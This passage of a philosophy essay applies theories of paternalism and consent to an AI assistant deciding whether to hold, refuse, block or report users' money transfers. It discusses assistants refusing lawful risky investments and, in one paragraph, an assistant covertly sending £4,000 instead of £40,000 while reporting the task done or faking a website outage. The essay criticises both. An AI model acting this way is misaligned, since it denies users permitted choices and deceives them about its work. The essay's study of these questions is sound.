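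He adds that the usual view would leave people with very little autonomy. Someone might pay for a brand-name medicine without knowing that their insurance covers an identical generic. They would have chosen differently if they had known, but it seems absurd to say they didn't direct their own purchase. On the usual view, almost any choice that turns out to be less than ideal would fail to count as autonomous for the same reason.

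Taylor treats lies differently, arguing that a deceiver undermines someone's autonomy by setting out to control what they decide, and succeeding. On this account, a doctor who knows that a patient will refuse any drug with sexual side effects takes over his decision if she gets him to take one by telling him it has none. If another doctor tells her patient the same thing because she believes it, he is just as badly informed, but the decision is still his.

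### What is left of the case for seizing the man

Taylor doesn't discuss Mill's bridge, but his argument is easy to apply to it. If two men with identical thoughts step onto bridges that look the same, one sound and one rotten, then by Taylor's reasoning both men direct themselves equally well. So anyone who seizes the man at the rotten bridge overrides an autonomous decision, and Feinberg can't defend the seizure by saying the choice was nobody's.

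The passer-by might instead appeal to consent, which Taylor thinks ignorance can undermine. He describes a patient whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin. She agrees to a biopsy because she thinks it involves only a tube down her throat. She makes the decision herself but does not consent to the incision it requires. Similarly, the man at the bridge has not consented to a fall.

This helps the passer-by less than it seems to. The surgeon needs the patient's consent because he is going to cut her, but the passer-by isn't going to make the man fall. The man hasn't consented to being grabbed either. He never agreed to fall, so he hasn't waived anyone's help, but that doesn't show that the help may include force.

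Feinberg has a good answer, although to use it he has to stop calling nonvoluntary choices "the genuine choices of no one at all". The man at the bridge hasn't chosen to risk drowning, even if the decision to cross was entirely his own. His life is worth saving, so the passer-by has a reason to stop him. But Feinberg then has to admit that the man's own good justifies the force, and insist that it no longer does once the man knowingly accepts the risk.

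Taylor also distinguishes between autonomously trying to do something and succeeding. Someone who says the wrong words at a wedding may be fully autonomous in trying to marry and still not be married. If the bridge is certain to collapse, the passer-by prevents only an attempt that would have failed, but if it will probably hold, he may well be preventing a successful crossing that the man chose. Taylor's argument therefore gives some support to Mill's condition that the danger be certain, which Feinberg dropped.

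### Who decides that someone can't decide

Szerletics's doubts about soft paternalism concern mental capacity, the ability to make decisions about one's own life. He reports that the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, treats people as unable to make a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. People have these abilities to different degrees, so any threshold is partly arbitrary. Medical experts also disagree about how to define and assess capacity, and some writers on disability think other people draw the line to suit the majority.

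Capacity also depends on the situation and on the help a person gets. Someone who can't follow a loan agreement alone may follow it if a friend goes through it with them. Szerletics notes that more and more legal systems are adopting supported decision-making, in which others help a person reach a decision instead of making it for them. This is the strongest part of his case, because if an hour's help would enable someone to decide, anyone who stops them without offering it is relying on an incapacity that the help could have removed.

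Mill worried about how courts identified incapacity. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* he warned that people who do "what nobody does" risked a *commission de lunatico*, a legal inquiry into their sanity that could cost them their property. In a footnote quoted by Szerletics, he complained that investigators pried into the details of a person's daily life and presented anything out of the ordinary to the jury as evidence of insanity. In an 1858 newspaper article, Mill wrote that people in madhouses could hardly make themselves heard, because others took even their sober statements of fact for delusions.

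Szerletics suggests that Mill would have accepted support as an alternative to soft paternalism, though he admits that this is speculative. Some of his evidence is weak. In discussing how good relationships can strengthen autonomy, he cites Mill's 1846 remark that insane paupers had "no relations" able to protect them, but Mill more likely meant relatives who could protect them from ill-treatment. The passages about lunacy hearings are better evidence, at least for the claim that Mill wanted people to judge capacity by what someone could actually do.

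The opening section of the Mental Capacity Act deals with both worries. Under it, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before treating them as unable to. The qualification "by itself" leaves others free to ask questions when a decision is very odd. Feinberg's tribunal for the man with the axe works in much the same way, but it judges the man's state of mind partly by his reasons. Mill's complaint shows the danger of this when investigators treat every unusual reason as a sign of madness.

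Feinberg accepts that the law must draw lines through matters of degree. He repeats a remark that pressure the US Supreme Court thought too weak to make a confession involuntary would plainly have been enough to invalidate a will. This shows that a line can be useful without marking a natural boundary. It also gives Szerletics some support, since a suspect surely deserves as much protection as an heir, and the lower standard suited the prosecutors. Still, somebody at the bridge has to judge whether the man can decide for himself, and a passer-by who lets go of him has also made that judgment.

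In Gerald Dworkin's version of the bridge, the traveller speaks only Japanese. There is nothing wrong with his mind, and he only needs an interpreter. If the passer-by can translate the warning on a phone in time, he should do that and not hold the traveller. If he can't, he has to hold the traveller back while he finds someone who can. So in an emergency, holding a person back is sometimes the only way to support him. The demand for support has much more force against long-term restrictions, as when a family controls a disabled man's money for years without ever trying to explain his choices to him.

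### The hidden listing and the drunken transfer

In (A), all of these critics would let the assistant tell the user about the fraud listing. They disagree about what it may do when a warning can't reach the user in time, as when the transfer is due while the user is asleep. The strictest hard antipaternalists would let the transfer go through. So would *The Duty Against Paternalism*, unless the user had agreed beforehand to let the assistant stop such transfers. A more moderate hard antipaternalist could accept a hold until the user wakes up and hears about the listing, but would then let them send the money even if they refused to believe it.

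Taylor's argument more readily allows a hold in (A) than intervention at the bridge. A fraudster lies to control what the user does with the money, so the user's autonomy is already compromised. If the platform's founder instead sincerely believed in a hopeless scheme and had lied to nobody, the user's autonomy would be intact. But the platform would still need the user's consent to take the money, and the user agreed only to invest in an ordinary firm. Szerletics's objections hardly apply, since the user is capable of deciding once the assistant has explained the listing clearly.

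In (C), the user is drunk or manic. Hard antipaternalism protects only competent adults, and Arneson notes that an extremely drunk person can be temporarily incompetent. A hard antipaternalist could therefore allow a hold on a very drunk user's transfer, but not on one from a user who has had a few drinks and feels bold. Taylor's argument is about ignorance and false belief, so it doesn't count against a hold placed because the user is drunk or manic.

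*The Duty Against Paternalism* would rule out even this hold unless the user had consented to it. But people can consent in advance. Feinberg mentions Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A user who has had manic episodes could likewise, while well, tell the assistant to hold any large transfer they request during the next episode.

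The argument from capacity would allow a hold in (C) once help had failed. The assistant could state how much money would be left, ask the user to explain the plan in their own words, and offer to make the transfer in the morning. If a drunk user accepts the offer, the assistant doesn't have to impose a hold. A manic user may understand and remember every figure but still be unable to weigh them, which is enough for incapacity under the Act if the mania is the cause. A trusted friend may then help more than another explanation from the assistant. If the user can weigh the risk with the friend's help, the assistant should send the money. If not, the hold may last for weeks, during which the user should keep getting help with the decision.

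## Whether graver harm may raise the standard of consent

Suppose two users have each had three drinks and understand their requests about equally well. One tells the assistant to move £50 to the investment platform, and the other tells it to move £40,000. Feinberg would probably have the assistant send the £50 and hold the £40,000, because he thinks a choice must be more voluntary when it could do the chooser more harm. But the two choices are equally voluntary, so the only reason to treat them differently is how much each user could lose. A hard paternalist would give that kind of reason, and Feinberg says he never weighs a person's good against their right to decide.

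### Buchanan and Brock's charge

The American philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think that anyone who uses a rising standard is doing this weighing, whether or not they admit it. They don't object to it, since they use a rising standard themselves. *Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock 1986) discusses how to make decisions for elderly people who can't make their own, and their 1989 book has the same title. They write about competence, the ability to make a particular decision. This is narrower than voluntariness, because a competent person may still be misinformed or under pressure.

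Buchanan and Brock hold that how competent a patient must be depends on how other people rate the risks and benefits of the patient's choice. Minimal competence is enough for a choice that looks much better than the alternatives, but the highest level is needed for one that looks much worse. They say that a test of competence should protect patients' well-being as well as their self-determination, and that no way of weighing the two is uniquely correct. They think Feinberg's sliding scale strikes the same sort of balance, although he describes it as giving self-determination absolute priority. Pope, who accepts hard paternalism under certain conditions, similarly argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

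If they are right, Feinberg's ban on hard paternalism may forbid very little. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, argues that a variable standard turns the ban into a tautology. When we judge someone "sufficiently competent", we have already counted the danger to them, so no reason to overrule them remains. If we wanted to overrule them, we would have judged them insufficiently competent.

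Feinberg has a partial defence. Buchanan and Brock let outsiders judge both the danger and what the patient hopes to gain, while Feinberg counts only the danger. So he would set the same standard of consent for the mechanic who wants to buy her garage and for someone who wants a yacht, if both could lose the same amount. But he still sets a higher standard for both than for someone risking £50, and he has to explain why.

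### Able to accept but not to refuse

Raising the standard of consent when the harm is graver has an odd result in medicine. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, describes a patient called Joe who needs a safe operation that may save his life. Agreeing is low-risk and refusing is dangerous, so Joe might be competent to agree but not to refuse. Buchanan and Brock accept this result. Many others find it incoherent, because either answer requires Joe to understand what will probably happen both with the operation and without it.

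Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, show that a sliding scale of competence can give strange results. Two doctors examine a patient who declines further tests because he is in no pain and would rather wait. They agree about everything he says and understands, but one thinks his illness may be dangerous and the other doesn't. The scale may require the first doctor to call him incompetent and the second to call him competent, although they disagree only about his illness.

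Culver and Gert also describe a severely depressed man who is starving himself and refuses a drip and electroconvulsive therapy. He understands his situation well. One day he feels slightly less hopeless and agrees to both, but just before the doctors put in the drip, he refuses again. Nobody would have questioned his competence when he agreed, and his understanding hasn't changed since. Culver and Gert would overrule his refusal because it is seriously irrational, and they think doctors should admit that this is the reason. They call it seriously irrational because he will die and neither he nor anyone else will gain anything from it. They regard the claim that nobody ever overrules a competent patient as a legal fiction, and they expect competent patients to be freer without it. Buchanan and Brock reply that an open rule of this kind would invite abuse, because others would call the choices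 of people with unusual values irrational.

Feinberg would look for signs that the depression had distorted the man's choice, which he can do without calling the choice irrational. But the change of mind is still a problem for Feinberg, because if the depression makes the refusal nonvoluntary, it is hard to see why the man's consent an hour earlier was any more voluntary.

The philosopher Mark Wicclair developed this asymmetry objection most systematically, but den Hartogh thinks he is only partly right. Someone with the authority to make a decision has it whichever way they decide, so nobody can have the authority to accept an operation but not to refuse it. Some decisions may still require more competence than others. A person might be competent to choose between three fairly safe options but not once somebody adds a fourth that could ruin them. We can therefore set a higher standard for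 a dangerous decision, provided it applies to both accepting and refusing.

The drunk user with £40,000 would then lack the authority either to approve the transfer or to refuse it. This matters less than it would in a hospital, where a surgeon needs valid consent before operating, even if the operation is plainly a good idea. An assistant told not to send the money doesn't need the user's authority to leave it where it is. But the lack of authority becomes a problem again when doing nothing is also risky, as when a drunk user wants to sell shares that are falling fast.

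### The arithmetic of error

The mistakes assessors make may explain the rising standard better than anything about the choices themselves. An assessor can accept a choice that the person wasn't able to make, or overrule one that they were able to make. As the risk rises, the argument goes, the first mistake becomes more damaging than the second. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 articles and books and found this argument in seven of them. They add that few of these writers explain in detail how they weigh the two mistakes, so what follows is a reconstruction.

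Let *q* be the probability that a choice is voluntary enough. Let *H* be the harm of allowing a choice that isn't, and *W* the wrong of stopping a choice that is. Allowing the choice has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *H*, and stopping it has an expected cost of *q* × *W*. Allowing it is therefore better when

*q* > *H* / (*H* + *W*).

If *W* and *H* are both 1, the assistant should allow the choice when it is more likely than not to be voluntary. If *H* is 9 instead, the assistant should be at least 90 per cent sure that the choice is voluntary.

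So far the assistant can only send the money or refuse for good. Suppose it can also hold the transfer overnight, and that the hold always reveals whether the choice was voluntary. If it was, a hold harms the user much less than a refusal, perhaps 0.1 instead of 1, because it only delays the investment by a night. Replacing *W* with 0.1 gives the probability of a voluntary choice that the assistant needs before it can send the money without a hold.

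| Harm of allowing a nonvoluntary choice (*H*) | Send rather than refuse if *q* is above | Send without a hold if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

If a transfer has an *H* of 9 and is 95 per cent likely to be voluntary, the expected loss is 0.45 from sending the money at once, 0.95 from refusing and about 0.1 from a hold. Refusing is the worst option, even though there is a 5 per cent chance that the transfer is not voluntary. So the assistant will be justified in holding a transfer far more often than in refusing one.

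Real holds don't always reveal the truth, because a user still under a fraudster's influence in the morning may give the same confident answers as the night before. But even if a hold caught only half of the nonvoluntary choices, the assistant would still need to be about 98 per cent sure before sending the money without one. The harm done by the hold itself matters more than how many of these choices it catches. If the mechanic will lose the garage unless she pays by five o'clock, holding her money until the next morning does as much damage as refusing. *W* is then 1 again, and the assistant should send the money if it is more than 90 per cent sure.

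Pugh raises a difficulty for the view that the bar must rise with the danger. Wrongly overruling someone may also be a greater wrong when more is at stake, because major decisions do more to determine whether people live by their own values. If *W* rises from 1 to 9 along with *H*, the bar for sending rather than refusing drops back to 0.5. Pugh is responding to the philosopher Thomas Douglas, who defends a stricter test for patients who refuse treatment by pointing to the harm of wrongly accepting their refusals.

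The bar for sending the money without a hold stays at about 0.99, however, as long as the harm from a night's delay is still only 0.1. When both mistakes are serious and checking does little harm, it is worth checking. Pugh reaches much the same conclusion without figures. He would require the same level of ability for every decision but ask for better evidence when the stakes are high. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, while a stricter threshold reduces one and increases the other.

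### Better evidence or a better choice

In these calculations, *q* is the probability that a choice meets a fixed standard. A higher bar means that the assistant must be more certain that the user's choice meets that standard, not that the user must be calmer, better informed or more thoughtful than the standard requires. Suppose the user in (B) is tired and a bit excited but can state the chance of losing everything, and that this is voluntary enough for a £500 investment. If the assistant is almost certain that the user is in this condition, the calculations give it no reason to demand more of them when the investment is £40,000.

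Feinberg himself draws this distinction when he discusses the presumption of nonvoluntariness. On page 126 he says that when the presumption is strong and the harm grave, the standards of voluntariness "need not be higher than in other cases", though the standards of evidence should perhaps be stricter. He suggests the law of wills as a partial model. He is stricter about irrevocable harm because nobody can correct a mistaken judgment afterwards, and this reason also concerns evidence.

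Feinberg's rules of thumb require a more voluntary choice when the risk is greater. Even conclusive evidence that a man who wants heroin knows the facts would not, alone, satisfy him. Berens and Kim therefore count him among the 22 writers in their review who think the threshold should rise with the risk. Another 12 think only the standard of evidence should rise, and seven accept neither view. An English court took the majority view in a case about refusing treatment, saying "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

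The arithmetic supports the 12, and their view also makes better sense of Joe. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone (2021)* avoids the asymmetry by starting from the usual assumption that patients have capacity and treating what a reasonable person would choose as evidence of whether a particular patient does. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose doctors offer Joe's operation to 1,000 people, of whom 960 are able to decide about it and 40 are not. If 10 of the 960 and 15 of the 40 refuse, only 40 per cent of those who refuse are able to decide, compared with about 97 per cent of those who accept. Refusing doesn't make Joe any less able to decide, but it gives the doctors a reason to check an ability they would otherwise have assumed he had.

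The philosopher Ian Wilks doubted there was any real difference between asking for better evidence and raising the standard. If a teacher sets an easier exam, he argued, she lowers the standard her students have to meet. Pugh answers that a student who passes an easy exam without learning the material still hasn't learned it. The exam has given the wrong result, and the teacher can find this out only if she has some idea of what learning the material means apart from passing.

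Wilks is right that a person may not notice whether they face a higher threshold or closer checks, since either way they have more to do before they get what they want. But the difference affects which questions others may ask. Pugh describes an elderly man, Elliot, who breaks his leg and tells hospital staff that he won't go back to his care home. The nurses think he may be confused and depressed. They could ask a specialist in old-age psychiatry to see him, or ask his daughter what he has said about the home in the past, and either might show that he is able to decide. If the staff raised the threshold instead, the same evidence might not be enough. Closer checks take time, cause distress and can damage someone's confidence when others keep questioning their judgment, so Pugh would save the most thorough ones for the riskiest decisions.

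The assistant should therefore ask the user with £40,000 only for things that help show whether they understand the risk and are acting freely. It could ask them to state the chance of losing the money and to confirm the instruction when sober, but not to write an essay on portfolio theory.

### Where welfare still counts

The arithmetic doesn't completely vindicate Feinberg. Adding *H* and *W* requires comparing the harm a person might suffer with the wrong of overruling them, and Buchanan and Brock can fairly call this weighing welfare against self-determination. If Feinberg gave self-determination absolute priority here too, *W* would be infinite, the bar would fall to zero, and the assistant could never refuse a transfer that had even a slight chance of being voluntary. Feinberg plainly doesn't believe this, since he would keep arsenic from a diner without being certain that the diner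 was mistaken.

His view still differs from hard paternalism, because *H* counts only if the choice is not voluntary enough. If the assistant were certain that the choice was voluntary, *q* would be 1, and it would have to send the money however large *H* was. A hard paternalist counts the harm even then, and might well refuse if *H* were 9 and *W* were 1. Feinberg can therefore keep his priority for choices known to be voluntary, and admit that he weighs the two kinds of mistake when nobody knows whether a choice is voluntary.

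Nobody is ever quite certain, and this leaves room for abuse. Suppose the assistant has asked every sensible question, found nothing wrong and ended up 95 per cent sure that the choice is the user's own. Another hold would turn up nothing new. If *H* is 99, an assistant following the formula would refuse for good, and 95 in every 100 such users would lose a choice that was really theirs. Feinberg would let them go ahead, because he thinks people must stand aside when they find no sign of illness or error. To get that result from the formula, he would have to set *W* above about 5, which means deciding how much harm to some people to accept in order to avoid overruling others. It seems better to treat his rule as a limit on the arithmetic. The assistant can use the formula to decide when to stop and ask, but the small doubt that remains after a fair inquiry should not count as a reason to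 refuse.

Den Hartogh asks where the fixed standard comes from. If only self-government mattered, he argues, it should be enough that people can tell their options apart and pick one. Anyone who asks for more seems to be thinking about how people will fare if they choose badly. Feinberg can answer that he wants to protect people from harms they haven't chosen to risk, and den Hartogh accepts this for someone like the man at the bridge, who will be glad to learn of his mistake. He thinks the answer is less convincing for a person with dementia who wants to spend her own money and will resent being stopped, whatever anyone tells her.

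Den Hartogh considers whether the standard could rest on a broader idea of autonomy, as shaping one's life around fairly stable values. A manic user's plan might then deserve less deference because it clashes with what they have cared about for years. But the damage a decision could do to the life the person has been building would also matter, so the standard would again rise with the stakes. He concludes that we should openly state all the reasons for overriding someone instead of hiding some of them in the word "competent".

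This is good advice even for those who want to keep Feinberg's limit. Concern for people's welfare probably does affect how much understanding we require, as well as which choices we check. Wicclair warned that people who favour paternalism will set the standard "arbitrarily and unattainably high" when they think the risks are great. One protection is to fix the standard before anyone knows what the user will choose. An assistant could tell the user at the start of a hold what it needs to know, and send the money once it has a satisfactory answer. If it keeps adding conditions after the user has met the original ones, it is no longer checking whether the choice is voluntary.

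## Whether declining, delaying or telling someone counts as interference

Mill's passer-by physically stops someone, and Feinberg wrote about legislators, who can send people to prison. An assistant can do neither. In the savings case, beyond warning the user, it can mostly just delay or decline its own help, and it isn't obvious that this interferes with anyone. If it doesn't, an assistant could decline to help with the informed user's investment in (B) without breaking any rule of Mill's or Feinberg's.

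### Refusal as keeping one's distance

Mill opens the last chapter of *On Liberty* by saying that when a person's conduct concerns nobody else, society may show its disapproval only through "advice, instruction, persuasion, and avoidance by other people". Declining to help looks like avoidance. The user still has the savings, the bank's app and a telephone, and could probably make the transfer alone in a few minutes. Feinberg seems to leave room for refusal too, since he protects a patient's choice of an unwise operation only if the surgeon is willing to perform it.

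Mill's allowance is narrower than it looks, though. He lets people avoid someone if they think it necessary "for their own good", meaning the good of those who keep away. This covers a man who wants a pleasant evening and so stops going to the pub with a friend who becomes unbearable after four pints, but not one who stays away to make the friend drink less.

An assistant that declines a transfer to save the user from a loss isn't protecting itself, though the company that runs it might be. Suppose the company refuses all transfers to unregistered platforms because it doesn't want to deal with the complaints. That is avoidance in roughly Mill's sense, and the company would refuse however shrewd the user was. So Mill's remark about avoidance gives companies some freedom to choose what business they do, but it only weakly supports refusing a particular user for that user's own good.

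### Shiffrin's test and the borrowed car

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin would call that last kind of refusal paternalistic, even though it involves no force. Her definition, which Groll quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), covers omissions as well as acts. One person behaves paternalistically towards another when the behaviour meets four conditions:

- It aims to have, or to avoid, an effect on the other person or on what is legitimately theirs to decide.
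- It puts the first person's judgment or agency in place of the other's.
- It concerns the other's own interests, or matters legitimately under their control.
- The first person does it because they think their own judgment or agency in these matters is, or probably is, better in some respect.

A refusal in (B) meets all four conditions. The assistant declines in order to keep the user out of the investment, it follows its own opinion of the risk instead of the user's, the money is the user's, and it refuses because it thinks it judges such risks better than the user does. A warning doesn't meet the second condition, since the user still decides. The company that turns everyone away to avoid complaints doesn't meet the fourth, because it has no opinion about any particular user's judgment.

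Groll tests this kind of view with two cases. Fatima has ignored her doctors' warnings about her hearing and wants to go to a very loud concert. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys. In the second, she can get there only in Rob's car, which she would take without asking, so he hides his own keys. Rob violates none of her property rights in the second case, but many people would still call his action paternalistic. Groll thinks it wrongs her, because competent adults have a right that no one else act solely or overridingly for their good without their authorisation.

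Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, objects that this would make ordinary birthday presents wrong. Amy buys her colleague Sam a novel because she thinks he will enjoy it, and she owes him no apology. But if Sam has asked her not to give him a book and she gives him one anyway, because she thinks he is missing out on the pleasures of reading, he has a complaint. Sheintul thinks any right that Amy infringes is a right against other people "taking over" matters that are Sam's to decide. Sheintul applies the same idea to Rob, who takes over Fatima's decision about her hearing.

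Sheintul explains the presents better than Groll does, but her verdict on Rob is doubtful. Fatima's hearing is her own business, but a decision about it doesn't give her a claim on someone else's car. The example gets much of its force from Groll's stipulation that Fatima has no other way to get to the concert. If there were a bus, she could say that Rob was being condescending, but she could hardly say that he had stopped her from going.

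The assistant's position is closer to a chauffeur's than to Rob's. The passenger owns the car and has given the chauffeur the keys, but she could drive herself. If he refuses to drive her to the casino and returns the keys, he has withheld only his own work. He may be self-righteous, and she may want to replace him, but she can still get to the casino. If he leaves with the keys, he has stopped her from driving there.

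A refusal can therefore be paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense without interfering with the user's choice. The remaining complaint is that it is insulting to have a machine distrust one's judgment. Begon, in *Recent Work on Paternalism*, reports the objection that such distrust need not be insulting, since everyone sometimes reasons badly. That seems fair when the assistant has noticed an arithmetic mistake, but less convincing in (B), where the user has the figures right and the assistant only dislikes the gamble.

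### When there is no other way

The chauffeur's employer can drive. A model in London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, helps to show what changes for someone who can't. They write

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*),

where *b* is what a person manages to do or be, *x* is the resources they have, *s* is the conditions of their society, *c* is their own characteristics, and *f* is the way they use the resources. For example, strong legs are a characteristic that lets someone turn a two-storey house into safe shelter. A person's freedom, *Q*, is the set of every *b* they could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them. London and Heidari count an AI system as one of the resources.

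When an assistant declines a transfer, it removes itself from *x* for that purpose. A user who can open the bank's app loses some convenience, but *Q* still contains the outcome they wanted. If the user is blind, the app doesn't work with their screen reader, and the nearest branch has closed, the same refusal removes that outcome from *Q*. The assistant is then like a chauffeur who has kept the keys, whatever it intended, and its refusal needs the same justification as a block.

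Most people fall somewhere in between. A user may be able to make the transfer only after forty minutes on the phone, and the model doesn't define how hard a route can become before it stops counting as an option. An assistant can at least tell the user what the other routes are and help them start on one.

A user may also get the same answer from many different assistants. Mill would leave sellers free to run their businesses as long as buyers are equally free to supply themselves elsewhere. He says this case for free trade is separate from the case for individual liberty, but he thinks a restriction infringes the buyer's liberty when its purpose is to make something impossible or difficult to get. If the main AI companies agreed on a rule against sending money to lawful but very risky investments, each assistant could tell the user to try another, but the others would refuse too. Such a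 rule would need the same defence as a legal ban, and neither Mill nor Feinberg could supply one in (B).

The case is harder to judge if the companies adopt the rule separately, perhaps because they all fear the same lawsuits. None of them has set out to remove the user's option. But the user still can't get help from any of them, so a company that knows its competitors also refuse can no longer defend its own refusal by saying that the user can go elsewhere.

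### What each step takes from the user

A hold delays the user, who may lose the whole opportunity if there is a deadline. Mill's view supports a hold long enough to deliver a warning, and Feinberg's supports one long enough to check a choice that looks doubtful. Begon quotes Feinberg's remark that there is "no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty", so even a ten-minute hold needs a reason, and an assistant shouldn't routinely pause every payment. The assistant also has to say when the hold will end. If it keeps a transfer "under review" for three weeks, it has refused without telling the user to look elsewhere, which is worse than an honest refusal.

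If the user has another practical way to act, a plain refusal withholds only the assistant's help. It doesn't have to meet Feinberg's test of voluntariness, because it leaves the choice with the user. But suppose the mechanic who wants to buy her garage must pay by five o'clock. If the assistant accepts her instruction at noon and declines at two minutes to five, it has used up the time in which she could have paid some other way.

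Refusing may also be bad service even when it interferes with nobody. London and Heidari say that an assistive system must help people advance the plans that matter to them, and they treat unjustified paternalism as one way of failing to. If a bank's own assistant declines to send money to a competitor, the user also has reason to ask whose interests it is serving, since the bank benefits from keeping the deposit. Mill thought people should be as free to advise a self-regarding act as to do it, and hesitated only over advisers who profit from their advice.

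A block takes away the user's power over their own money, including the power to act without the assistant, so it has to meet the most demanding conditions. On Feinberg's view, the assistant must already have concluded that the choice isn't voluntary enough, and must lift the block when that changes. Mill's reasoning would support a block only while the danger is practically certain and the user can't yet be told about it, or while the user is in no state to reflect.

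Reversing a payment takes away the same power afterwards, and it also affects the payee, who may be an honest firm that has already bought shares on the user's behalf. But if the bank can reliably retrieve a payment at any time within a day, the assistant can spare the user a hold by sending the money immediately and asking its questions afterwards. This would be a poor plan in (A), because a fraudster may empty the receiving account within minutes.

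An assistant could also change the task without telling the user. It might send £4,000 instead of £40,000 and report the task as done, or pretend that the platform's website is down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists lying among the clear cases of interference, and notes that people can be subject to paternalism without knowing what others are doing to them. The user loses the use of their money for a time and the chance to object, explain themselves or go elsewhere. Mill's passer-by grabs the man in plain view, and Feinberg's inquiry depends on asking the person questions, but an assistant that secretly changes the task neither acts openly nor asks.

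The assistant has no need to lie to someone in a severe manic state, because an open hold would keep the money just as safe. This is true even if one could defend the lie on the ground that Feinberg would let others restrain such a person by force. The one exception may be a user in (E) who could be in danger if a threatening caller watching their screen saw the assistant say that it suspected fraud. That user might want a false error message, though it would be better if they had asked for it beforehand, as people do when they agree on a code word with their family.

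### No time to warn

In a conversation, an assistant almost always has time to warn the user, because a payment doesn't go out until the assistant sends it. Mill's passer-by has less time, because the man at the bridge keeps walking while the passer-by decides what to do. But the assistant has to wait briefly after giving the warning. If it states the danger and sends the money in the same second, the user will read the warning too late to stop the payment. Mill wanted the man to be able to turn back, so his view also implies that the assistant should give the user time to read the warning before it sends the money.

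Software that works unattended is more like the passer-by. Suppose the user in (A) tells the assistant to move £40,000 in ten payments of £4,000, one a minute, and goes to make lunch. After the third payment, the regulator adds the platform to its fraud list. The assistant can check the list and stop within a second, but the user may take a quarter of an hour to notice a message. If the assistant sends a warning and keeps paying, the remaining £28,000 could be gone before the user reads it, so the assistant should stop the payments first and then immediately explain why.

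The assistant has to explain the stop immediately, because a user who believes the money has gone may rely on that belief, and one who doesn't know about the stop can't ask the assistant to continue. It should give the reason and tell the user how to resume the payments. If the user answers that they want to go on, lack of time no longer justifies holding the money, and the assistant needs another ground, such as Feinberg's view of people who disbelieve a proven fact.

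Stopping isn't always the safer choice. An assistant might sell a user's shares to pay for a house, then stop because it doesn't recognize the seller's bank details. That could leave the user with neither the shares nor the house. The assistant would do better to check the details before selling the shares, since it can't undo the sale.

Companies also choose how fast their assistants work. If people find a pause for reading warnings annoying and a company removes it, the company has created the shortage of time. It can still stop a payment in an emergency, but it can't fairly use that shortage to justify overriding users who would have had time to decide under a slower design.

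### Permission given in advance

Users can settle many of these questions before they arise. Suppose that in March a user tells the assistant to block any payment to a platform on the fraud list, even if they later insist on it. If the assistant blocks such a payment in June, it has the user's consent, and Groll would say that the block therefore doesn't wrong them.

But in June the user demands that the payment go through, so the assistant has two conflicting instructions from the same person. If the user set up the block because they feared that someone would talk them into paying, the June demand is what they wanted the assistant to resist. Or they may simply have changed their mind. Mill thought that people should generally keep their engagements with one another, which they make partly because their wishes may change. But a permanent veto over one's own payments is somewhat like the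 slavery contract he rejected, although it gives up far fewer future choices.

A delay on cancelling the block avoids both problems. The user might arrange in March that any request to remove the block takes effect only after 24 hours. A caller who says the offer closes within the hour could not then get the block removed in time, but a user who really has changed their mind would only have to wait a day. After that day, the assistant can no longer rely on the March permission.

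The permission also covers only what the user had in mind. Someone who switches on "scam blocking" has not asked the assistant to stop lawful but risky investments, so the permission doesn't apply in (B). Whether it covers a firm that the regulator listed for late paperwork is less clear, and the assistant could find out by showing the user a few examples when they turn the setting on.

Some users never authorise help in advance. Groll thinks we can often presume authorisation, as people do when they give presents or throw surprise parties. An assistant could presume that nearly everyone would welcome a brief hold on a payment to a fraudster, just as Mill's passer-by presumes the man doesn't want to fall in the river. But the presumption ends when the user says the help is unwelcome. It can support a hold in (A), but not a block in (D), where the user has heard the warning and rejected it.

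Companies may hope to get permission from everyone through their terms of service, where a clause on page thirty might say that the company may delay, decline or reverse transactions to protect the customer. Berman (2020), writing about American law, describes a dispute over a draft restatement of the law of consumer contracts. The drafters held that meaningful assent was disappearing from the common law, and consumer advocates denied it. Berman thinks the drafters were right, but finds the remedies that courts offer afterwards, such as refusing to enforce unconscionable terms, inadequate.

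Clicking "I agree" is very weak evidence of what the user wants, whatever force such a clause has in court. An investor who skips a forty-page risk statement still accepts some risk, because the investor knows roughly what the statement is about. But few people who skip the terms of a banking assistant suspect that they are agreeing to let it telephone their brother.

The company can still use the terms to describe its service, so that a refusal breaks no promise. An ordinary refusal needs no permission anyway. But a block or a disclosure needs more than the terms, because the assistant is using the user's own account or secrets against their present wishes. The company should ask for permission to do these things separately, and let users who say no keep using the assistant.

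### Telling another person

Telling a user's brother something can't be undone, whereas an assistant that holds a user's money can release it the next morning. Feinberg counts privacy as part of a person's own domain, and his extra caution about irreversible harm should apply to a helper's mistakes too. So an assistant should tell someone without the user's permission only if a hold wouldn't prevent the danger and it has serious grounds for thinking that the user's choice isn't voluntary enough. It should then choose someone who can help and share only what that person needs to know.

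In the savings case, a hold is nearly always enough, so the assistant will rarely have reason to contact a relative. The bank's fraud department is different, because it can already see the account and may be able to warn other customers. In (B), the assistant has nothing to report to either.

In a conversation about suicide, an assistant has no transfer to delay. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. She had told it about suicidal thoughts that her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know about. Months after her death, the friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations.

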